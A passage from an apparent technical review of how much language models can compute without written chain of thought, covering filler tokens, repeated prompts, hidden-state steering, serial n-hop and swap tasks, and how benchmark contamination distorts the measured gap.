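The claim that execution matters most rests mainly on results from mathematics, because the evidence from logic is weaker. On ContextHub's deductive problems, a plan alone raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 23.0% to 55.8%, and step-by-step execution raised it to 64.8%, so planning accounted for most of the gain. However, the 23.0% score for direct answering looks too low, since Mistral 7B, a weaker model, got 59.2% on the same problems. On FOLIO, chain of thought changed accuracy by only −2.9 to +6.4 points, which leaves little gain to divide between planning and execution.

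Writing a plan also adds tokens, and so computation, but it hardly helped on GSM8K. This suggests that extra tokens help a model little unless they record results. Filler tokens allow a more direct test of this.

### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Filler tokens are fixed text, such as a row of dots, placed between the question and the answer. The network computes hidden states for them at every layer, as it does for any other token, but the text contains no information about the problem.

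Wei and colleagues' early test with dots found no benefit. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a more thorough version on a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of varying lengths, up to that of the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some.

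This result depends mostly on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems on which chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the other seven tasks the gap was below 5 points, and on one of them it was negative, so there was little gain for filler to reproduce.

Lanham and colleagues also paraphrased the reasoning, which left accuracy about the same, so the benefit did not depend on the exact wording. Removing the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. However, reasoning that changes a model's answers does not always make them more accurate. Cutting the reasoning short had its second-largest effect on answers to LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, yet chain of thought raised accuracy on it by only 1 point.

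Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler with the right training. They trained a very small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. In a simple version, the model gets a list of two-digit codes and has to decide whether there are three whose first digits add up to a number ending in 0 and whose second digits do too. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the answer is yes, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10.

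Dots can help because the model can check every pair at once. The hidden state at one dot can hold 97, the sum of 75 and 22, while other dots hold the sums of other pairs. In the next layer, the model searches at each dot for a third code that would bring the sum to zero, and at the dot holding 97 it finds 13. The final position then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Longer lists need more dots because they have more pairs (12 codes make 66), but they don't need more layers.

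The model solved 3SUM perfectly with filler dots but failed on longer lists without them, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions whose steps were independent of each other. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning, did not teach it to use them. This may be why GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler on ordinary benchmarks, though Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would be the same.

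### Filler and repeated problems in newer models

Some newer models do benefit from filler tokens without any special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tests them on 907 mostly easy competition problems, chosen to limit contamination, and on generated arithmetic problems. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45.2% of the competition problems correctly when it had to answer immediately. Adding filler after the problem raised this to 51.0%, and stating the problem five times raised it to 51.2%. On the arithmetic problems, filler raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, and stating the problem ten times raised it to 59.8%.

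Both versions use the strict request for an immediate answer and the ten solved examples described earlier. In the repeat version, the problem appears again under the labels "Problem (repeat 2):", "Problem (repeat 3):", and so on. In the filler version, the instruction tells the model that a count from 1 to N will follow the problem to give it extra space to work. The prompt then gives the problem once, followed by "Filler: 1 2 3" and so on up to N.

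The benefit varies widely between models. The table gives accuracy on the competition problems.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated five times | Filler counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
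| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 19.1% | 18.4% |

Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model with a measurable gain, improving from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. Repeats tend to work better than filler for weaker models, while the strongest Claude models gain about the same from either. A small amount of either helps. Opus 4.5 reached 49.2% when the problem was stated twice and 49.0% with a count to only 30. Too much filler can reduce the benefit. Opus 4 scored 44.0% with a count to 300 but 40.6% with a count to 3,000.

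Greenblatt compared the conditions with paired tests, which matter for an effect of this size. If the two scores for Opus 4.5 came from separate sets of 907 problems, the 5.8-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 1% of the time. The paired test gives a probability of about 4 in 10 million. This corresponds to a standard error of about 1.15 points and implies that filler corrected roughly 80 wrong answers and made roughly 30 correct answers wrong.

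The smaller gains are less certain. Greenblatt's comparison across models includes 72 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0007. The gains for Opus 4.5, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would easily remain significant, but DeepSeek V3's gain from filler, with a p-value of 0.03, would not.

A reader suggested that the announcement of "extra space" might itself be prompting the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 by changing the wording and the filler separately:

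| Instruction | Filler present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Announces filler tokens that give extra space | Yes | 51.1% |
| Does not mention the filler | Yes | 50.4% |
| Calls the numbers "distractor tokens" | Yes | 51.1% |
| Announces filler tokens that give extra space | No | 45.8% |

Accuracy rose whenever filler was present, however the instruction described it, and barely changed when filler was promised but absent. The content of the filler also made little difference. Accuracy was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text.

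*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger effects in open-weight models. On short chains of equations, filler roughly doubled accuracy, from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3 had gained only about 2 points on Greenblatt's competition problems, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on the task. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the model computes hidden states for those tokens before it has seen the problem. In a test that combined recalling a fact with addition, counting in a scrambled order raised accuracy by about 10 points less than counting normally.

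Extra computation could explain roughly 13% of the gap for Opus 4.5. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6% of the competition problems, 45.4 points more than with direct answers, and filler recovered 5.8 of those points. The rest of the gap requires something that filler doesn't provide, most plausibly written intermediate results. This split is approximate because the model may use computation more effectively at reasoning tokens than at filler tokens. Greenblatt also could not rule out that filler and repeats help only with arithmetic, which most of the problems involve.

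An answer given after filler or repeats of the question is still a direct answer, because the model writes nothing before it. But either method would reduce Opus 4.5's measured gap by about 6 points, so evaluators should report whether they used one.

### Why filler cannot add layers

Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute, but no more layers at each position. The hypothetical 40-layer network from earlier has room for only three of Euclid's divisions, at 12 layers each. With 300 filler tokens, it does far more computation in total, but if one position finishes computing a remainder at layer 12, later positions can use it only from layer 13 onwards. A fourth division therefore still doesn't fit, though it would if the model wrote the remainder down.

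Filler may still help with serial problems by letting the network do parts of a step in parallel. In the earlier formula L/s, filler can't change L, the number of layers, but it could reduce s, the number of layers each step takes. For example, to multiply 35 by 23, the network could compute 35 × 20 at one position and 35 × 3 at another. If this cut a step from 12 layers to 10, the 40-layer network could fit four steps instead of three.

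This would explain why filler helps with Greenblatt's arithmetic, which is quite serial. One generated problem is (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down to a whole number. Five of its six operations form a chain in which each needs the previous result.

Brauer and colleagues applied a logit lens to DeepSeek V3 to see how it uses the filler. A logit lens converts a hidden state from any layer into token probabilities, as though it came from the last layer. A typical problem gives ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for 3da − 79. The values in the chain are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164.

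Without filler, these values appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. On this task, filler therefore looks more like a single forward pass spread over many positions than a hidden version of written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

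They also tested whether the model uses what it computes at the dots. For 409 pairs of problems, they took the information that later positions read from the dots in the first problem and inserted it into the second. This changed the answer to the second problem 34.7% of the time, and in 6.4% of cases the model gave the first problem's answer.

Theoretical work draws the same line between width and depth. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial amount of filler can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose number of simple counting gates grows only polynomially with the input. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that filler can add to what a transformer computes by allowing more parallel computation,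 not more serial steps. A long enough written chain of thought, by contrast, can take a transformer beyond TC⁰. These proofs concern scaling as inputs grow, so they don't give the number of steps that a particular model can fit into one pass.

### Changing a hidden state directly

As the first section described, Mehrafarin and Konstas raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's direct accuracy from 46% to 85%, above its chain-of-thought score, by changing one hidden state. Because of how they found the direction of that change, the result doesn't show that the model could solve most of the questions without reasoning.

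A hidden state is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. For each question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the question with a chain-of-thought prompt and save the hidden state at layer 29 for every token the model writes. This gives about 185 states per question.
2. Run the same question with a prompt that asks for the answer alone. Replace the hidden state at the end of that prompt with one of the saved states, let the model finish, and compare its answer with the answer key. Repeat this for every saved state.
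3. Average the states that led to the correct answer to get c⁺, and the states that did not to get c⁻. About 17% of the states belong in the first group.
4. Compute c⁺ − 0.5c⁻, which points towards the successful states and away from the failed ones. Run the direct prompt again, turn its last hidden state to point in this direction without changing its length, and let the model write its reply.

The second step uses the correct answer to choose the states. On a yes-or-no question, some saved states may make the model answer yes and others no. If the correct answer is yes, c⁺ is an average of states that make the model answer yes, and the final direction may do little more than give the model that answer. This is a serious concern because 22 of the 25 tasks are multiple-choice or have two possible answers. On one of them, deciding whether a logical expression is true or false, the model reached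 100% with replies averaging three tokens.

Turning the hidden state towards c⁻ instead lowered accuracy on the same task to 7%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The failed states may have pushed the model towards the wrong option, which would mean that the averages encode answers. Or they may have stopped it from giving a readable answer. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

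The choice of states is a less likely explanation on GSM8K, where a random state would rarely produce the right number. There the direction raised accuracy from 9% to 86%, about the same as the 85% with chain of thought. But the model no longer answered directly. It wrote 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 for the full chain of thought, and one of its replies contains the line "$21 + $50 = $71". The result is good evidence that a much shorter chain is enough, but not that the model can reach this accuracy without one.

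The direction does not seem to be a general signal to solve the problem properly, which should also work on other questions. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the directions for all the questions in each task and applied the average to those same questions, mean accuracy stayed at 46%. The average direction raised accuracy by more than 10 points only on GSM8K (from 9% to 32%) and a set of multistep arithmetic problems (from 0% to 48%), where it may just have led the model to write out short steps. They also trained a predictor to estimate each question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but it did not improve accuracy.

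Their most striking result is that the question-specific direction produced the right answer on 64% of the 1,867 questions that LLaMA got wrong both directly and with chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas interpret results like this as a sign that the model computes more than it writes in its reasoning. That may be true, but on multiple-choice questions, using the answer key to pick out successful states could produce the same result. Repeating the procedure with a deliberately wrong answer in the key could test this. If the resulting directions made the model give that wrong answer just as reliably, they would be encoding the key's answer rather than revealing an ability to work it out.

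## Building tasks whose steps must be done in order

Filler gives a network more positions to compute at but no more layers, so a direct answer should fail once a problem has too many steps that depend on one another. To find that point, an evaluator needs questions whose number of serial steps is known and can be raised without changing anything else.

### Why ordinary benchmarks can't count steps

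Harder benchmark problems usually have more steps, but they also tend to have longer texts, larger numbers and more obscure facts. Larger numbers alone can greatly reduce accuracy, as they did for GPT-4o Mini on GSM8K-Hard compared with GSM8K.

Missing knowledge also affects the accuracy gap. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark with questions of up to four linked facts, reports that chain of thought helps less when a model lacks the facts it needs. A small gap on such questions could therefore mean that the model can link the facts without writing out the steps, or that it doesn't know them. To tell these apart, researchers also ask about each fact separately. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the "compositionality gap", in which a model fails a two-hop question although it answers both single hops correctly.

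Even a model with unlimited room for serial steps would do worse on longer problems, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If it gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.9, accuracy is 90% for one step, 81% for two and 66% for four. A drop in accuracy as steps are added is therefore not enough to show that the network ran out of layers. The evaluator also needs the chain-of-thought score for each number of steps.

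### A task in which only the number of steps changes

Pointer-following is one of the simplest designs. The prompt contains a table of arrows:

A → F, B → D, C → H, D → A, E → G, F → C, G → B, H → E

It then gives an instruction: "Start at A and follow the arrows n times. Which letter do you reach?"

| Steps (n) | Path | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → F | F |
| 2 | A → F → C | C |
| 4 | A → F → C → H → E | E |

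The prompt has the same length at every depth, the answer is always one letter, and the model needs no outside knowledge. The arrows form a single loop through all eight letters. If A led to F and F led back to A, any even number of steps would end at A, and the model could answer without following the path. Each question uses a new random table, so the model can't memorize the answers. A model that guesses any letter except A will be right one time in seven.

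Other tasks use swaps. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) puts the letters A to D in four numbered boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps, with 300 problems at each of six swap counts. The model either writes the arrangement after every swap or gives only the final one, which a random guess gets right one time in 24. Asking for the whole arrangement matters because a random swap leaves any given box untouched half the time, so a 24-swap question about one box would have only about 12 relevant steps.

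In this design the prompt gets longer as the number of swaps rises, so the evaluator has to check that the extra steps, rather than the longer prompt, make the problem harder. One check is to include problems with no swaps. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), nearly every model was almost perfect on these problems, so the models could understand the task. The accuracy of small and older models such as GPT-3.5 then dropped sharply by two swaps, while GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 held up better, particularly with chain of thought. The paper also includes a baseline that ignores every swap and answers from the starting state. A model has to beat that baseline before its score is evidence that it follows the steps.

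Accuracy may also decline with more steps because later states are more complicated. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tests this by skipping the first k steps and starting the problem in the state they would have produced. The full and shortened problems end in the same state, but the models did better on the remaining n steps than on all k + n, so the number of steps is at least partly responsible for the decline.

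A task's wording can also make a model seem less capable than it is. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents each problem in six formats and reports each pretrained model's best result, because accuracy depended strongly on the format. In pilots for the four-box task, small models got almost no steps right with five unlabelled boxes, even when they wrote the steps out. The task's designers then labelled the positions and had the models restate each swap, so that the task measured tracking rather than formatting.

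### The theory of inherently serial problems

Interest in swaps comes partly from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of items, and composing permutations means carrying them out one after another. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write each permutation of five items as a list of the numbers 1 to 5. To compose two lists, they take the entries of the first in the order given by the second. For example, composing (2, 3, 1, 4, 5) with (1, 2, 4, 3, 5) gives (2, 3, 4, 1, 5), because the second list exchanges the third and fourth entries.

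Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a fixed-depth transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class for fixed-depth circuits described earlier. Composing a list of permutations of five items is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may slowly become deeper as the input grows. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If it does, no fixed-depth transformer can directly compose permutation lists of every length.

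Written steps remove the obstacle because the model writes the running result after each permutation, and each result depends only on the previous result and the current permutation. Li and colleagues prove that a fixed-depth transformer can solve the problem with a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list.

A much shorter chain would not be enough. For an input of length n, a chain of log₂ n yes-or-no tokens has only n possible forms, and a wide enough network can try all of them in parallel. Li and colleagues use this argument to prove that a chain this short leaves the transformer within TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little power, while a linear number adds substantial power on sequential problems.

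Li and colleagues then trained small transformers on the task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. To test whether written steps help simply by giving the model more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the running results but did not let them read those results back. These models still did much worse than the ones that wrote out the steps. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, the same extra training was enough for shallow models to handle lists of reasonable length.

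Like the proofs about filler, this theory doesn't give the depth at which a particular model will fail. Eight swaps also may not need eight serial steps, because a network could combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine the results in pairs. Eight swaps would take three rounds, and 1,000 swaps would take ten. An evaluator who sees a model answer eight-swap problems directly can conclude only that it managed the equivalent of about three rounds. This method also works on the arrow table, because a network can compute in parallel where two steps lead from each letter.

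The number of items also matters. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that fixed-depth shortcuts exist for "solvable" groups of permutations, a technical property that the permutations of four items have and those of five do not. The theoretical argument therefore applies only to tasks with five or more boxes, though a four-box task can still be hard for a given model.

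### Greenblatt's n-hop questions

Lookups of real-world facts are harder to combine in pairs. To merge "the winner of award number X" with "that person's birthday", a network would need the birthdays of all possible winners ready before it processed X. The number of hops should therefore be closer to the number of serial steps.

In January 2026, Greenblatt published results on n-hop questions built from facts that leading models already know. Whole numbers link the facts in each question, because many facts have a number as their answer and many others can be looked up by number. One four-hop question asks which US state was number N to join the union. The table shows how to find N and then the state.

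| Hop | Lookup | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age at which Che Guevara died | 39 |
| 2 | Best actress winner at the 39th Academy Awards | Elizabeth Taylor |
| 3 | Day of the month on which she was born | 27 |
| 4 | 27th state to join the union | Florida |

Greenblatt generates the questions as follows:

1. Draw an opening question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or the number of seats a state has in the House of Representatives.
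2. Put that question in place of the number in a template, such as "What element has atomic number X?" or "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in (1900 + X)?"
3. To add a hop, ask for something about the result, such as a state's flower or a winner's year of birth. If the answer is a number, it can go into another template.
4. Never use the same type of template twice in a question. "What element has atomic number (the atomic number of oxygen)?" would lead straight back to oxygen.

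He chose templates with enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same limit to intermediate results, since a model that could guess those would only have to do the last hop. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored very low on the two-hop questions, which suggests that guessing rarely gives the right answer.

He also avoided phrases that amount to a single lookup. For example, a model can answer "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" in one hop instead of two, because writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th president that the model can treat the phrase as another name for him.

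In the first of two checks, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, so by the formula qⁿ, missing facts should lower its accuracy on four-hop questions by only about one point (0.997⁴ = 98.8%). In the second, it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly with chain of thought, and more than 95% at each number of hops. The errors appeared to come from the model rather than from faulty questions. These results are weaker evidence about other models, which may know fewer of the facts.

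### How many hops models managed

Greenblatt tested direct answers with and without a count from 1 to 300 as filler, and used the method described earlier to keep Gemini 3 Pro from reasoning.

| Model | Filler | 2-hop | 3-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 31% | 7% |

Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. With its best prompt, GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Always giving the most common answer could score up to 5%, so Gemini's three-hop score is good evidence of three-hop reasoning, but GPT-4's and Opus 4's are not.

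Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5 on these questions, although Opus 4.5 was well ahead on competition mathematics without chain of thought. Direct accuracy in mathematics is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a model can look up in order. Facts learned in ordinary training also behave differently from invented facts taught by fine-tuning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models combined the invented facts only at chance level.

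Changing the facts, but not the number of hops, affected the scores as much as an extra hop might. Greenblatt made another two-hop set from facts he expected to be more prominent, keeping only the templates that ask for an element or a state by its number. With filler, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1.

Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who appear only in the original set. The solved examples in the prompt also changed, which may have affected Gemini. Either way, a score of "60% on two-hop questions" describes a model's performance on one collection of facts, so a comparison between models should use several collections.

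### Separating order from recall

A three-hop question requires a model to recall three facts as well as do three steps in order. To see how much the order matters, Greenblatt asked models to add up N facts that don't depend on one another. In one question, the model had to add uranium's atomic number (92) and Euler's age at death (76). A network can look up both numbers at once and then add them.

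Models were better at adding N facts than at answering N-hop questions, though the difference was smaller than he had expected. Their wrong answers were often close. With six facts to add, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, even though the median total was 288. Its answers tended to be too low, perhaps because it sometimes left out a number. Addition also requires some serial work, so this comparison reduces the dependence between steps but doesn't remove it.

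Adding a single dependent lookup gives a clearer result. In one set of questions, the answer is the sum of two numerical facts. In another, the answer is the name of the element whose atomic number equals that sum.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Opus 4.5 was given each question five times, and Gemini was given filler. The element questions don't use atomic numbers as starting facts, so the two sets don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a 78-point drop for a model that recalls almost every individual fact correctly. The final lookup is easy on its own, but it is hard here because it can't begin until the sum is ready.

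These questions go back to Leo Gao's 2023 prediction that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without chain of thought. His harder test question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler, Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time, far above its 36.0% across the whole set, while Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts. A model's result on a single question can therefore be a poor guide to its general ability.

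Greenblatt also removed the need for recall while still requiring the steps to be done in order. He gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each hop, such as a list of physics laureates by year, so that it only had to match text in the prompt. When he repeated the problem and tables, the model answered all two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for four lookups in order, provided that each is a simple match. Recalling a fact probably takes more layers than finding it in a table, which makes s larger in the formula L/s. The first result can also arrive after the network has passed the layers it needs for the next lookup, as *Hopping Too Late* found.

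Matching in the prompt can be hard, however. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt of seven short sentences to test 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asks for a birth year. In the version without background text, every model scored at least 99.1% when the year was stated directly. When finding it took two hops, most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%.

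### Plotting accuracy against depth

The results of a serial task are easiest to read as a graph of accuracy against the number of steps, with one line for chain of thought, one for direct answers and a level line for guessing. The table gives invented results for the arrow task, where a guess is right about 14% of the time. The last column shows how direct accuracy would fall if the model made independent errors on 2% of steps and had no limit on depth.

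| Steps | Chain of thought (C) | Direct (D) | Gap | 0.98ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 8 | 96% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% | 39 | 94% |
| 4 | 96% | 24% | 72 | 92% |
| 6 | 95% | 14% | 81 | 89% |

The chain-of-thought line stays close to the last column or above it, so the problems themselves remain manageable. The direct line falls below it after two steps and reaches the guessing level by six. A convenient summary is the depth at which D is halfway between guessing and C. Here the halfway level is about 55%, and a straight line between the results for three and four steps crosses it at about 3.1 steps. The largest gap is a less useful marker, because the gap stays large once direct answers have become guesses.

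Applying this method to Greenblatt's results puts Gemini 3 Pro at about 2.4 hops with filler and slightly under 2 without it. These figures assume that Gemini does about as well as Opus 4.5 when both use chain of thought, and that it answers single-hop questions almost perfectly. They also depend on Greenblatt's choice of facts.

Each depth needs enough questions to make the drop in accuracy clear. With 300 questions per depth, as in the four-box task, the standard error of each accuracy is at most 2.9 percentage points, which is small compared with a 30-point drop between neighbouring depths.

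Chain-of-thought accuracy also falls eventually as the number of steps grows. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents that each describe 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five by reasoning alone, and five models solved at most one. On the hardest kinds of problem in the six-format benchmark, leading reasoning models dropped to chance when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The gap can be small either because both conditions succeed, as at one or two steps, or because both fail, as at these depths, so readers need C and D to tell which case applies.

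### Results for GPT-6 Astra

Models released later in 2026 can solve problems with more steps when answering directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, reports direct accuracy on 1,000 n-hop lookup problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while GPT-6 Astra solved every problem, including those with ten hops. Astra was instructed to work in "immediate-recall mode" and give the answer as its first token. The provider reported no reasoning tokens.

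The graph for Astra would be a flat line at 100%, so the task can no longer show where its direct answers fail or whether filler helps. Filler did raise Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 12.4 points, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found gains from filler in many leading models.

Astra still has trouble recalling facts in order. Rohan Subramani, also writing in September 2026, devised 24 questions and put each to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol at least 20 times. In one, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To find the inventor, it has to go from Einstein's birthplace to a river, then to a capital city on that river, then to the airport that serves the city. Subramani then shortened the question by supplying the early results, which is similar to the control that skips steps.

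| Question starts from | Hops left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The hop counts include counting the letters as one hop. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. The difference between 62% and 70% is smaller than its standard error of about 9 points, but the drops on either side are too large to be sampling noise.

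Repeated attempts at one question can't show how a model would do on others, as Gao's question illustrates, and Subramani calls the tests not very systematic. But Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 questions, so there is likely a real difference between the models. Subramani also doubts that Astra was secretly writing out its reasoning, because no reasoning tokens were reported and it still missed some of the hardest questions.

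Astra's design may be part of the reason. Raschka discusses reports that it is a looped transformer, which sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Subramani suggests that looping gives the network several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and that a hidden state can carry back far more information than a single written token. This would address the bottleneck that *Hopping Too Late* found.

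The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Astra differs from Sol in other ways. A better test would take looped and ordinary networks of similar size and training and compare them on the same chains, once with the facts in the prompt and once with the model recalling them from memory. If looping mainly improves access to stored facts, it should help more when the model has to recall them.

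## Ruling out memorized answers and shortcuts

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It tends to raise direct accuracy more than chain-of-thought accuracy, because a model trained on a question together with its answer can give that answer immediately, even if the problem takes many steps. This makes written reasoning look less useful than it is. Shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the steps the evaluator wanted to test, usually have the same effect.

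### How memorized answers shrink the gap

Suppose a model can truly solve 45% of a set of questions directly and 90% with chain of thought, a gap of 45 points. It has also memorized the answers to 40% of the questions and gets those right either way. If the memorized questions are no easier or harder than the rest, the true accuracies still apply to the other 60%:

measured D = 40 + 0.6 × 45 = 67%

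measured C = 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 94%

Memorization shrinks the gap from 45 points to 27. It adds 22 points to direct accuracy but only 4 to chain-of-thought accuracy, because the model would have solved most of the memorized questions by reasoning anyway.

More generally, if the model has memorized a share m of the answers, a true accuracy of A becomes A + m(100 − A), and the gap becomes (1 − m)(C − D). As with lucky guesses, which change the scores in the same way, the share of direct-answer errors that reasoning removes stays the same. It is 45/55 = 82% without contamination and 27/33 = 82% with it. But someone who uses D to measure unwritten reasoning would still credit the model with 67% instead of 45%.

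Training on test questions can also improve a model's written reasoning, but the formula assumes that the model remembers only answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one trained on 15,000 clean examples and the other on about 13,700 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean one 42.5%. On the 2025 AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students, the contaminated version scored 40.0% and the clean one 21.7%. If contamination raises C by more than D, the measured gap is too large.

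*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes several ways that test questions get into training data. Some benchmarks, such as the 2024 AIME, take their questions from the web. Online quizzes reuse questions from other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, and papers and blogs quote questions as examples. Most of the contaminated entries that *Infini-gram mini* found matched both the question and the answer exactly, which helps a model that has to answer at once more than other forms of contamination do.

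*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes memorizing an answer from exposure to a type of task. A model that has seen three questions like those in GSM8K may have to work out the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next from habit. The difference between memorization and exposure matters a good deal for the accuracy gap. A model that has practised a certain kind of sum until it can do it in one forward pass has a real, if narrow, ability to do it without writing, while a model that remembers the answer to one sum can't do the next.

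### Checking whether direct accuracy falls with difficulty

The first check uses the existing questions and compares accuracy across difficulty levels. Without memorization, accuracy should fall as questions get harder. Memorized answers are as easy to recall for hard questions as for easy ones, so memorization should make that drop smaller. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that, when answering directly and without recalling memorized answers, would solve 70% of easy questions, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones.

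| Questions | Nothing memorized | 40% memorized | 80% memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 82% | 94% |
| Medium | 40% | 64% | 88% |
| Hard | 10% | 46% | 82% |

Greenblatt found a pattern like the last column when he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on MATH and on past AIME and AMC problems. The model got 80% to 90% right without chain of thought, and its accuracy was unrelated to difficulty. He concluded that all three sources were strongly contaminated. With D that high, the gap can't exceed 10 to 20 points, even if reasoning helps much more on new problems.

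Poor difficulty ratings could also produce a flat line, and Opus 4.5 rated these problems itself. But its ratings predicted its accuracy on the problems Greenblatt collected afterwards, so poor ratings probably don't explain the flat line.

The check works only with direct answers that contain no reasoning, such as forced answers. Ariel and colleagues found that models asked for only the answer write out more working on harder questions. This working raises accuracy on those questions, so accuracy could stay flat as difficulty increases even if the model has memorized nothing.

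A downward slope is weaker evidence against memorization than a flat line is for it, because the check catches heavy contamination but can miss a moderate amount. In the middle column of the table, accuracy still falls by 36 points from easy to hard questions, even though memorization has raised the average from 40% to 64%.

It also casts some doubt on results from earlier sections. Qwen4-Max scored 83.9% with forced answers on questions from MATH-500, which is a sample of MATH. If the model had memorized some of those answers, its true gap on competition mathematics would be larger than the 15 or 16 points that Ariel and colleagues measured.

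### Greenblatt's 907 problems

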